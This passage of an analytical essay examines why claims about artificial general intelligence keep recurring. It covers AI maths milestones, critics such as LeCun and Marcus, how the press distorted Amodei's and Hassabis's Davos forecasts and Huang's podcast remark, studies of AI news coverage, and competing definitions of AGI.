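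The Riemann hypothesis was this kind of threshold, and people had named it long before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, described it as the mathematical result they had chosen as a warning sign. In December 2024 he told his readers to imagine how they would feel when an AI proved it, and to feel that way immediately, because the news would predictably come. Hardly anyone can do this. A week before the proof, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected one in 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, though he adds that many of them rarely update their numbers. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before it appeared.

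Tao had been much closer on the general trend. In December 2025, Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reported his prediction that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some high-profile ones. OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems came ten months later. An expert can thus foresee the trend and still be surprised by a particular event, and such events make the headlines.

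People can overreact afterwards. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders on real-money prediction markets raised the chance from 5% to over 50% that someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, before 2028. Mowshowitz, who is not an AI sceptic, thought the old price was too low and the new one was an overreaction.

This account explains the timing of the mathematical news well, but companies also choose when the steps come. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put its model to work on the million-dollar problems, at a cost of millions in computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Rivalry determined when OpenAI made the attempt, though the proof still required a capable model. Someone also has to connect an advance in number theory to AGI before it becomes part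 of that debate.

### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong approach to human-level intelligence. Kahn (2026) reported his argument in January in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. LeCun said language models succeed because "language is easy". They can pass the bar exam, he argued, but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. He thinks they lack a "world model", an ability to predict what will happen next and what their own actions will cause. He could not imagine AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, working without one. His new company hopes to train world models on video.

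Recent results have weakened part of this empirical objection. Agents now finish software jobs that take an engineer more than a day, so either such work doesn't require a world model or language models have acquired something that serves as one. Software may be easier for them because a computer reports the result of each action immediately. But Anthropic has also shown Fable 5.2 controlling robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that it beat most AI systems built to control robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. LeCun can fairly reply that Fable works from camera images, while his prediction concerned language models and training on text alone. Unscrewing a bottle cap is also much simpler than housework, so the lack of domestic robots still supports his view.

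Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest question. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason better. The results of late 2026 do little to answer this objection, because they show what models can do after enormous training, not how efficiently they learn. Learning quickly from little experience is itself an ability that researchers can test, although Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would probably call Bach's objection prescriptive, a demand about how a system gets its ability. In January, Demis Hassabis listed such learning among AI's missing capabilities, along with continual learning and better long-term memory.

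Two weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, Ben Goertzel told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first criticism no longer applies to the best systems, since no human had managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis before Claude helped to do so in November. The creative spark is harder to judge. Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI's paper on its October result, a major step towards the hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Alpöge's description of the November proof gives Claude more credit. He had chosen the ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, but Claude then made dozens of suggestions that left him "in awe".

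None of this meets the standard Hassabis set, which was for AI to invent important conjectures, not only prove them. He called that "much harder". Fable did choose its own question about company registration fees, but competent researchers do that routinely. AI has advanced furthest on problems that a proof can settle. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that physics also needs experiments, to choose between theories that are equally consistent on paper. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the units of text that models process, and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

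The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He argued from history, recalling that Marvin Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that a summer would be enough to solve computer vision, and that Sam Altman had announced AGI in September 2023, perhaps as a joke, before taking it back within hours. By 2026 Marcus was also making a technical case, calling language models "deeply flawed imitators" and saying that the gains from adding data and computing power had already begun to fade. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* contrasted his view with Greg Brockman's estimate that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there".

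Marcus made the point about fading gains in October 2025, when METR's faster period begins. METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research, so he could still be right that size alone brings smaller gains than it did. The claim that the models only imitate is much harder to maintain, because they have produced proofs that nobody had written. His historical point still holds, because premature announcements are a good reason to distrust the next one. But confident statements about what AI could not do, such as Litt's and Tao's, also have a poor record.

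The new results have done least to weaken the objection about ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests like METR's favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. He cites OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI, in which models handle much shorter jobs than the tests suggest. At OpenAI, the length of job that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected from the METR chart. Hong (2026) made a more direct check in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, giving six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard the institute expects of its employees, not even the two named in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

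## The view that conferences and newsrooms drive the cycle

Some stories about AGI report a new model, but many report only what an executive said. According to the third explanation, the debate keeps returning because interviewers at conferences and on podcasts regularly ask executives about AGI, and newsrooms turn the answers into headlines. This can happen without anyone lying, and whether AI is improving quickly or slowly, as long as the remarks are easy to report and repeat.

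### Why a remark makes easy news

An executive's forecast gives an editor nearly everything a story needs. Readers know the speaker's name, the date fits in a headline, and a rival's different date supplies conflict. Reporters can get the quotation with almost no effort, because conference organisers usually film the event and put it online. Checking whether a model can do an engineer's job takes far longer, and few reporters could do it themselves.

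The World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos also brings speakers and reporters together for a week every January. *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout would be* (Shontell, 2026) describes more than a dozen meetings that Fortune's editor-in-chief had with senior executives there in a single week. The opinions she collected ranged from AI replacing every job to job growth over the next decade, and three came from executives she did not name.

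Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke on a panel and gave at least three interviews during the 2026 meeting. In one, Kantrowitz asked him when it would be time to declare AGI. In another, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor Hassabis's view that memory chip shortages and a retreat from open research could slow AI down. CNBC's *Davos 2026* (2026) covered Google's place in the AI race, AGI and jobs. The trip to Switzerland thus produced four occasions for news, and Google did not have to release anything.

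News organisations also help run the events they cover. The editor-in-chief of The Economist chaired Hassabis's panel. Shontell's article and Kahn's Fortune report from the same week end with invitations to Fortune technology conferences, in Aspen and Atlanta respectively. This does not prove that conference income changes what Fortune prints, but a magazine that sells tickets to hear executives has a reason to treat what they say as important.

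Newsrooms can also benefit from excitement about AI. *AI hype in journalism*, which draws together a 2026 special issue of *Digital Journalism*, reports that staff at the Associated Press relabelled existing automation projects as "AI", and describes this as a way of winning money and standing. It also reports that journalists quoted mostly government officials and administrators when the subject was automation, but turned to technology executives once the subject became "AI".

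### "The Day After AGI"

The Davos panel on 20 January 2026 illustrates this well because reports of it can be compared with what the speakers said. The Forum called the session "The Day After AGI", a title that implies AGI will arrive. Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor, began by admitting that this was "perhaps slightly getting ahead of ourselves". She then asked Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether they stood by the forecasts they had given her at an event in Paris the year before.

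The World Economic Forum later published a machine-generated transcript, which may contain small errors. Minton Beddoes reminded Amodei of his forecast of a Nobel-level model by 2026 or 2027. He answered that exact timing was always hard to know, but that he did not think the forecast would be far off. He said some of his engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He guessed that models "might be six to 12 months away" from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do.

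His forecast depended on a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build better models. AI can't speed up some parts of that loop, such as making chips, in the same way, and he said there was a lot of uncertainty. He could easily see the process taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

Minton Beddoes recalled another of Amodei's predictions, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Amodei said he would stick with it. He added that AI might be better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that". He explained that the two forecasts differed because labour markets adapt, so jobs disappear more slowly than machines learn to do them.

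Hassabis also kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive capabilities would exist by the end of the decade. He said the natural sciences would take longer than coding and mathematics because they may need experiments. He thought "one or two missing ingredients" might remain, including the ability to come up with a good question. He counted robotics as part of AGI, and later described his timeline as five to ten years.

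Amodei's answers never contain the term AGI. Anyone who reported his date for AGI had to decide which of his forecasts counted as one.

### How the reports changed the forecasts

The first confusion appeared the same day, when *El debate que sacudió Davos* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, reported that the two men's predictions suggested AGI could surpass human abilities within one to five years. On the panel, that range had referred to the loss of office jobs. *LA IA ya no pide permiso* (2026), from the Argentine publisher Perfil, then credited the same range to Amodei alone. This made him sound more cautious than he was, since he had guessed that AI would beat humans at everything in one to two years, or a little more.

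English-language reports concentrated on software engineers. In *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months*, an article for the financial news service Benzinga, Haider (2026) fairly summarized the prediction, writing that models could take over "most, if not all" of engineers' tasks. But the article reproduced a post on X that quoted the prediction as "all of what software engineers do", leaving out "most, maybe". The headline added "I Don't Write Any Code Anymore", as if Amodei were talking about himself and not quoting his engineers. According to a note at the end, Benzinga produced the article partly with AI tools.

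The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, went further and put quotation marks around a sentence Amodei had not said. Its headline, *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (Rahul M, 2026), went on to call this a "terrifying prediction". The article's text was more careful, with "most or all" instead of "everything". Hindustan Times kept Amodei's remark that it was hard to know exactly when something would happen, but changed another quotation so that a model "may be doing all" of an engineer's work.

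Sensational wording did not always mean a worse report. Small (2026) opened *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, a piece for Entrepreneur magazine, with the idea that engineers "may soon be an extinct species", but he quoted "most, maybe all" correctly and ended with Amodei's doubts about chips and training time.

Kahn's Fortune report on 23 January was the most careful about Hassabis, giving his definition of AGI and listing the abilities he thought were missing. It was much looser about Amodei. According to Kahn, Amodei had told his audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. Amodei's "might" had become "would", his "most, maybe all" had become "all", and "entry-level" had been dropped. The last change matters most, because it turned a forecast about half of junior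 office jobs into one about half of all office jobs.

Kahn also opened with Hassabis's phrase "nowhere near", which came from the interview with Kantrowitz (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*), not from the panel. Hassabis was talking about the highest human creativity, which his definition of AGI requires, so Kahn's paraphrase is defensible. But a reader who doesn't know that definition would probably think Hassabis found current AI much weaker than he did. In the same interview, Hassabis said these models would certainly be a key component of AGI.

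The next day *AI Luminaries Clash At Davos Over How Close Human-Level Intelligence Really Is*, on the technology forum Slashdot, copied Kahn's paragraph about Amodei word for word. Some readers argued about what AGI means. One thought it was at least 50 years away, but he had in mind a robot that could walk into any house and rewire it. On the same day *AGI* (2026), from the cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber, opened with almost the same sentences as the Hindustan Times article, under a new headline in which the two executives "sound the alarm". A few days later NDTV's *A Tale Of Two Strategies* reported that Amodei had suggested AGI could arrive within one to two years, which is close to his meaning but leaves out "maybe a little longer".

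The table shows what remained of the two men's forecasts at each step. A dash means that the article did not cover the point.

| Source, January 2026 | Software engineers (Amodei) | Human-level AI (Amodei) | Office jobs (Amodei) | AGI (Hassabis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum transcript, 20th | Models "might" do "most, maybe all" of the work in 6–12 months | Better than humans at everything in "maybe" 1–2 years, perhaps a little longer | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in 1–5 years | 50% by the end of the decade; all human cognitive abilities; one or two ingredients may be missing |
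| Infobae, 20th | Whole job in 6–12 months | AGI in 1–5 years | Up to half of beginners' office jobs could go in 1–5 years | 50% by the end of the decade; cannot yet form original hypotheses |
| Perfil, 21st | Whole job in 6–12 months | AGI in 1–5 years | Up to half of entry-level office jobs could go in the short term | 50% by the end of the decade; cannot yet form hypotheses |
| Haider, 21st | "Most, if not all" tasks in 6–12 months | – | – | – |
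| Small, 21st | "Most, maybe all" of the work in 6–12 months | – | – | – |
| Kahn, 23rd | All developers' work within a year | "Nobel-level" research within two years | 50% of white-collar jobs gone within five years | 50% "within the decade"; his definition and the missing abilities |
| Shontell, 23rd | Engineers obsolete in 6–12 months | – | AI will replace "lots of jobs" | – |
| Slashdot, 24th | As in Kahn | As in Kahn | As in Kahn | 50% in a bracketed note; no definition |
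| NDTV, by the 27th | – | AGI in 1–2 years | Large-scale job losses | 50% by 2030; a general definition in place of his |

The coverage preserved numbers much better than hedges. Every article that covers Hassabis's forecast includes his 50%, probably because a percentage already expresses uncertainty and a writer can't shorten it. Amodei expressed his doubts with words like "might" and "maybe", which are easy to cut. Definitions fared worst, since only Kahn reported the one Hassabis actually uses.

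The reports did not become steadily less accurate with time or distance from the event. Infobae mixed up two forecasts within hours, whereas NDTV was more accurate a week later. Nine accounts from a single week show how hedges disappear, but not how often this happens. Amodei really did tell a room of powerful people that AI might surpass humans at everything within a couple of years, so even a perfectly accurate report would have alarmed readers.

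The stories about a "clash" were less fair. Amodei suggested on stage that he and Hassabis might agree about jobs except on timing. He said he preferred Hassabis's slower timeline and wished they had five to ten years. Both thought the main question was how soon AI systems could build better ones. A headline saying that both men wanted to go slower would also have been accurate, though less exciting.

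### Davos in earlier years

AGI had come up at Davos before. In January 2024, Sam Altman said at a Bloomberg event there that AGI could arrive fairly soon but would change the world and jobs much less than people expected. In 2025, according to Hindustan Times, most of the talk about AI concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just startled the industry. Still, Amodei told the Wall Street Journal during that meeting that AI could surpass humans at almost everything within two or three years.

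His date had therefore hardly moved by January 2026, and Hassabis said outright that he was on "the same kind of timeline". Much of the week's news was the two men repeating what they had said a year earlier. This is the best evidence in the Davos case for the third explanation, because the forecasts brought a new wave of stories but contained little new information.

But one part of Amodei's answer was new. He based his guess about software engineers on a change at his own company, where some engineers had stopped writing code. Reporters who led with that remark chose the most newsworthy thing he said, and it concerned real progress in AI.

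AGI also had to compete for attention. Jordamøn (2026), in *The AI Debate at Davos*, wrote that President Trump dominated the news so much that anyone following the coverage might have thought the 2026 meeting was entirely about Greenland. Elon Musk, in his first appearance at Davos, said AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Jordamøn noted that Musk had been making versions of this prediction for years.

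### Huang on the Lex Fridman podcast

Jensen Huang's remark about AGI on 23 March 2026 is the clearest case of a comment becoming news without a new product. The Nvidia chief talked for more than two hours on Lex Fridman's popular interview podcast, mostly about chips, software and how he runs his company. The part about AGI lasted less than two and a half minutes, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.

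Fridman raised the subject, recalling Huang's point that any AGI timeline depends on the definition. He then offered what he called a "ridiculous definition perhaps", under which an AI would count if it could essentially do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a successful technology company. Huang asked whether it had to be a good company. Fridman said only that it must be worth more than a billion dollars, and asked whether such an AI was five, ten, 15 or 20 years away. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

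He then explained how he had read the question. Fridman had said a billion, "and you didn't say forever". An AI agent, he said, might create a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, and soon go out of business. He said many such companies had appeared during the early internet boom, and most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could build today. He called the scenario possible but did not claim it had happened. Fridman warned him that he was going to get a lot of people excited.

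Less than two minutes after his announcement, Huang added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent". Fridman had first described AGI as an AI able to do Huang's job, which is running Nvidia. By that standard, Huang had said that AGI does not exist. He had agreed only that an AI might have a lucky success with an app, a far weaker claim than the one people remember.

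Journalists noticed this at once. Field (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'*, put the quotation in her headline for The Verge, but it was followed by a line saying that he "then seemed to slightly walk back the claim". Jacobs wrote a whole article about the gap between Huang's claim and his examples. A week later, Kahn used the remark to introduce a long Fortune piece on why nobody agrees what AGI means. Even there, the photo caption quoted Huang as saying that "AGI has already been achieved", without the "I think" from his answer to Fridman.

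Coverage further removed from the interview treated the caveat worse. gentic.news, a site that labels its articles as AI-generated, published *Jensen Huang Claims NVIDIA Has 'Achieved AGI' in Lex Fridman Interview* (2026), which relied on a post on X that quoted the sentence. The article changed Huang's "we" to Nvidia, so one company seemed to be announcing an invention. Only about 200 people had viewed the page, so it can't have misled many, but it shows that a story about AGI can now be made cheaply, without a reporter or a recording of the interview.

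Investors seem to have reacted little to the remark. Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after the podcast, according to Fortune (2026). A one-day change that small could have any cause, but it gives no sign that the remark raised the share price.

In both cases the host supplied much of what made the story. The Forum chose a title that assumed AGI would arrive, Minton Beddoes asked for updates on old forecasts, and Fridman wrote the definition that Huang accepted. This weakens critics' argument that AGI talk is simply a sales technique, because Huang was answering a question and added a caveat that made his answer less impressive. But he could have refused the definition, and his September post on X counts against the third explanation, because he wrote it without an interviewer, a conference or a newsroom and it still made the news.

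### What studies of news coverage found

Readers of case studies may suspect that someone picked the worst headlines. Content analyses avoid this problem by sampling articles according to fixed rules and recording the same features in each, such as whom the journalist quotes and whether the article stresses benefits or costs. Several research teams have done this for news about AI, and their results reflect worse on the companies, and better on journalists, than critics of hype would expect.

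The evidence that best supports those critics is also the oldest. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen led a study of British news at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also supplied 33% of the different sources quoted, almost twice as many as universities. In a companion analysis, which Nieman Lab also describes, Brennen and his co-authors suggested that British coverage tended to create the expectation of a "pseudo" AGI. If they are right, readers could pick up something like the idea of AGI from articles that never used the term.

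*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the most detailed study of sources. It covers 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three trained graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, and a check on part of the sample showed that they generally agreed.

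Overall, 46% of the articles mainly stressed AI's benefits and 37% mainly stressed its costs, but the balance varied widely with who was quoted. Vicsek and colleagues call a source "invested" if that person has a stake in the particular AI the article discusses. This includes university researchers developing a system as well as company staff. Of the 52 articles that quoted only invested sources, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 46% of the 115 that quoted both invested and other sources and 12% of the 41 with no invested sources. Articles that quoted only invested sources were also almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as those with no invested sources.

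The study can't show that quoting a developer makes an article positive. A reporter covering a successful new product will naturally call its maker, so the good news may come before the quotation. The group of 41 also includes articles that quote nobody, where the writer may simply be arguing a case. The Wall Street Journal further complicates the comparison because it supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was by far the most positive of the three papers, with 58% of its articles mainly stressing benefits. Comparing 71% with 46% is more informative than comparing 71% with 12%, since both groups in the first comparison include an invested source. But only an experiment that changed the sources and kept the story the same could settle the question.

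Journalists could also depart from their sources' views. About a fifth of the articles that quoted only invested people still mainly stressed drawbacks, and a closer reading showed that the reporters had added criticisms of their own. This happened in 38% of the New York Times articles that quoted only invested people, compared with 7% of those in the Wall Street Journal.

Vicsek and colleagues found very little hype in the ordinary sense. Most articles contained neither grand promises about AI nor complaints that it had disappointed people, and the complaints were more common. Grand promises usually took up one or two sentences and were linked to people in industry who were developing the product. Ninety per cent of the articles were mainly about the present. Terms like "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and journalists who used them tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic.

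*Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen, examines AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. Its main finding is "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that the newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. They reported struggles over that direction between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and all three often compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change.

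Magalhães still faults the journalists. He argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, they ended up serving the interests of the big technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The criticism fits the Davos panel well, since the title "The Day After AGI" assumes that AGI will be built. It is weaker as a general charge, because Magalhães grants that these companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid. A reporter who wrote in 2023 that AI would matter a great deal was right. Journalists would have misled readers only if they implied that nobody could influence how AI developed.

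In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski examined how journalists describe the machines themselves, using 18,032 English-language articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. They sorted the articles with software and read some by hand, looking for words that credit language models with human-like thinking. A report that a chatbot "understands" or "wants" something can make AGI seem closer than any forecast does. They found such language, but it was neither dominant nor uniform, and it varied more with the outlet and its editorial culture than with the region.

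Coverage outside rich countries depends more on outsiders. *AI hype through an African lens* (2026) analysed 724 online publications from 26 English-speaking African countries, dated June 2022 to December 2023. Western authors dominated the coverage and focused on technical and economic aspects. Technology sections carried 36% of the articles. Readers in those countries therefore often got a Western account of AI, even from local outlets. Similarly, Infobae's and Perfil's readers got their news of AGI from a panel in Switzerland.

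### Cautious papers and loud headlines

These studies seem to contradict the Davos and Fridman cases, but none of them covers the months when executives began announcing that AGI had arrived. Brennen's team worked in 2018, the American sample ends in June 2022, the Manchester and Groningen sample in September 2023, and the largest one in 2024. A later project, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. It also ends before Davos 2026, and headlines alone can't show whom an article quoted or whether its text included a caveat.

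The newspapers in the samples also differ from most of the outlets that retold Amodei's forecast. The New York Times and De Volkskrant have specialist reporters and editors who can ask for another source. Benzinga published its account early the next morning with help from AI tools, and Slashdot republished Fortune's. Prestigious outlets can also be inaccurate, as Kahn's loose paragraph about Amodei shows. But the researchers found large differences even among elite newspapers, so the rest of the press may not have been as cautious.

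A larger problem is that most of these studies measured tone, whereas the third explanation is about attention. Sceptical articles and corrections still add to the coverage of AGI. Field's subheading, Jacobs's rebuttal and Kahn's essay on definitions were all good journalism, and together they kept Huang's sentence in the news for a week. Newsrooms could therefore drive the cycle even when they report carefully.

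Evidence on the amount of coverage is thinner, and it favours the rival explanation that AI keeps improving. Vicsek and colleagues counted the articles about AI in three newspapers from 2010 to 2024. The number was tiny until 2015, rose to a peak in 2019, fell, and then jumped in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. Davos took place throughout those years except when the pandemic interfered, and it did not produce a comparable jump. However, the count covers all AI news, and AGI stories are a small part of it. Testing the third explanation properly would require counting AGI stories week by week and checking whether they rise with conferences and interviews when no company has released a new model.

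Some journalists think the remedy is to stop reporting forecasts. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the technology writer Charlie Warzel suggests that a healthy press should concentrate on what AI can do now and leave hypothetical futures to the companies. The American papers were largely doing that in 2021 and 2022. The advice is harder to follow when the forecaster is also building the system. From Amodei's guess about software engineers, for example, readers could learn something about Anthropic's plans as well as about the future. Rather than drop forecasts, reporters could print the conditions along with the date, and ask someone with no stake in the forecast for their view. Vicsek and colleagues found that journalists often quoted independent researchers, but quoted activists in only eight of 208 articles.

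## The view that an unsettled definition keeps the question open

The Indian newspaper Financial Express reported Jensen Huang's remark to Lex Fridman that "we've achieved AGI" and then described AGI as "a theoretical stage of artificial intelligence that humans have yet to reach". Both statements could be true, because Huang was using Fridman's billion-dollar-company definition, while the newspaper meant a machine that could learn any intellectual task a person can.

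The fourth explanation of the recurring debate is that people disagree about what AGI means, so they cannot agree on what event would show it has arrived. One person takes a new model as proof of AGI while another finds the same model far short of it, though neither is mistaken about the model. The question stays open, and the next announcement revives the debate.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, notes that serious people said AGI had been achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She thinks the differences between definitions used to be harmless. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities are "highly jagged", so it may meet one definition years before the next.

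### Six definitions and the systems of late 2026

The table below applies six definitions to the best public systems of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier sections introduced five of the definitions. The other comes from *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which Benjamin Todd summarises in *Do we already have AGI?* The paper grades a system by how many tasks it can do and how well it does them. A "Competent AGI" matches the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including thinking about its own thinking.

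| Definition of AGI | Do the best systems meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, since the first chatbots | Users can describe new tasks, and the models attempt them without more training |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer (Mollick) | Almost | Models match experts at many tasks but show poor judgment in parts of others |
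| As good as the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks (Google DeepMind) | Arguable | Far above the median in coding and mathematics, but weak at learning from long experience |
| Can start, grow and run a technology company worth over $1 billion (Fridman) | Not shown | Huang described how it might happen but named no such company |
| Highly autonomous, and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No | Much valuable work is physical, and models still fail at many routine office jobs |
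| Has all the cognitive capabilities people have (Hassabis) | No | Models have not invented a theory like general relativity, and their ability to go on learning is limited |

Toner largely agrees with the one plain answer of yes. She thinks the ChatGPT of November 2022 was below human level in most ways, but general in a way that no earlier AI had been. She would have dropped the term "AGI" then. Instead, people coined another, "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which she drily calls "obviously a totally different thing".

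DeepMind's definition is the hardest to apply. Early in 2026 Todd judged that AI had not met it. He thought systems were still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, and running a vending machine while someone tried to scam them. He also thought they couldn't learn from experience over more than about a week. Part of this list is already out of date. Models now finish software jobs that would take a person more than a day. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the first version of Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. Learning from long experience is still a weakness, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that alone keeps a system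 below a median skilled person.

The charter's definition has two parts, breadth and autonomy. According to Business Standard, Astra's main advance was in autonomy, but it scored only 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step office work. Todd reads the charter as requiring employers to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, but AI could meet a looser reading of "most" much sooner.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, one of the most famous events in the history of AI, is a good test of this explanation because it surprised experts and nobody seriously doubts it. It did not change any answer in the table. People who date AGI to the first chatbots already thought it had arrived. Hassabis wants a system that can invent great conjectures, but the proof settled one that was already 167 years old. Proving theorems is a tiny part of the paid work that OpenAI's charter covers,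 and no company came out of the proof.

### How wording moves forecasts

The dates experts give for human-level AI also depend on the description used. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives the median forecasts as 2047 for the first description and 2116 for the second.

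Those answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Perhaps respondents pictured jobs such as nursing and plumbing when asked about "every occupation" but thought about "every task" more abstractly.

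The form of the question also mattered. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects like this can move forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A newspaper could have cited the same survey to report that AI researchers expected machines to overtake people by 2047, or that they didn't expect it until the next century.

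The researchers answered when GPT-4 was about half a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Their median dates were already 13 and 48 years earlier than those in a survey from the previous year. The 2047 date is therefore not a reliable guide to what the field believes today, but the gap between the two answers is still a reason to be wary of any forecast quoted without the wording of its question.

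A clearer definition would not end the disagreement about AGI. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only part of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, illustrates this by replacing the word AGI with a more specific milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems with enough chips, robots and power plants to go on copying themselves if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and expects many people who say AGI is already here to find her view "absolutely crazy". Cotra sees that reaction as an advantage of the milestone, because it reveals a disagreement that the word AGI had hidden.

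### Whether the vagueness is deliberate

People who talk about AGI often don't say what they mean by it, though they could. One possible reason is that vagueness suits them, and the best evidence for this is OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Business Standard, the launch materials made no formal claim. OpenAI got its headline without committing itself to anything others could check, and Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

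Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly said much the same a few days earlier. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* quotes him calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". Another OpenAI leader welcomed reporters to the AGI era within about a week of his remarks. In 2025 Milan, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that everyone now says AGI is badly specified and then discusses when it will arrive. He compared them to people who say an Ivy League education is no guide to quality but still give weight to the degree.

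These episodes show that OpenAI's leaders know the term is vague and use it anyway, but not that anyone made it vague on purpose. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, admitted the problem long before the term was worth billions. OpenAI has also had a definition on its website since 2018, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), a report on the launch, quotes it in its opening sentence. If the company had wanted to keep the term vague, it could have removed the definition. Altman's remark also fits the theory poorly, because someone who relied on the term to raise money would have little reason to call it irrelevant.

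People other than sellers also have an interest in what the word means. Todd objects to saying that AGI is here because it is "rhetorically deflationary", since people who believe they already have AGI, and whose lives look much the same, may ignore warnings about what comes next. He wants to keep the word for something that could transform the economy. That is an honest reason to prefer a demanding definition, but it is still based on how he wants listeners to act. Cotra writes that the word "practically begs to be watered down", and tries not to use it.

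### Whether vagueness is normal

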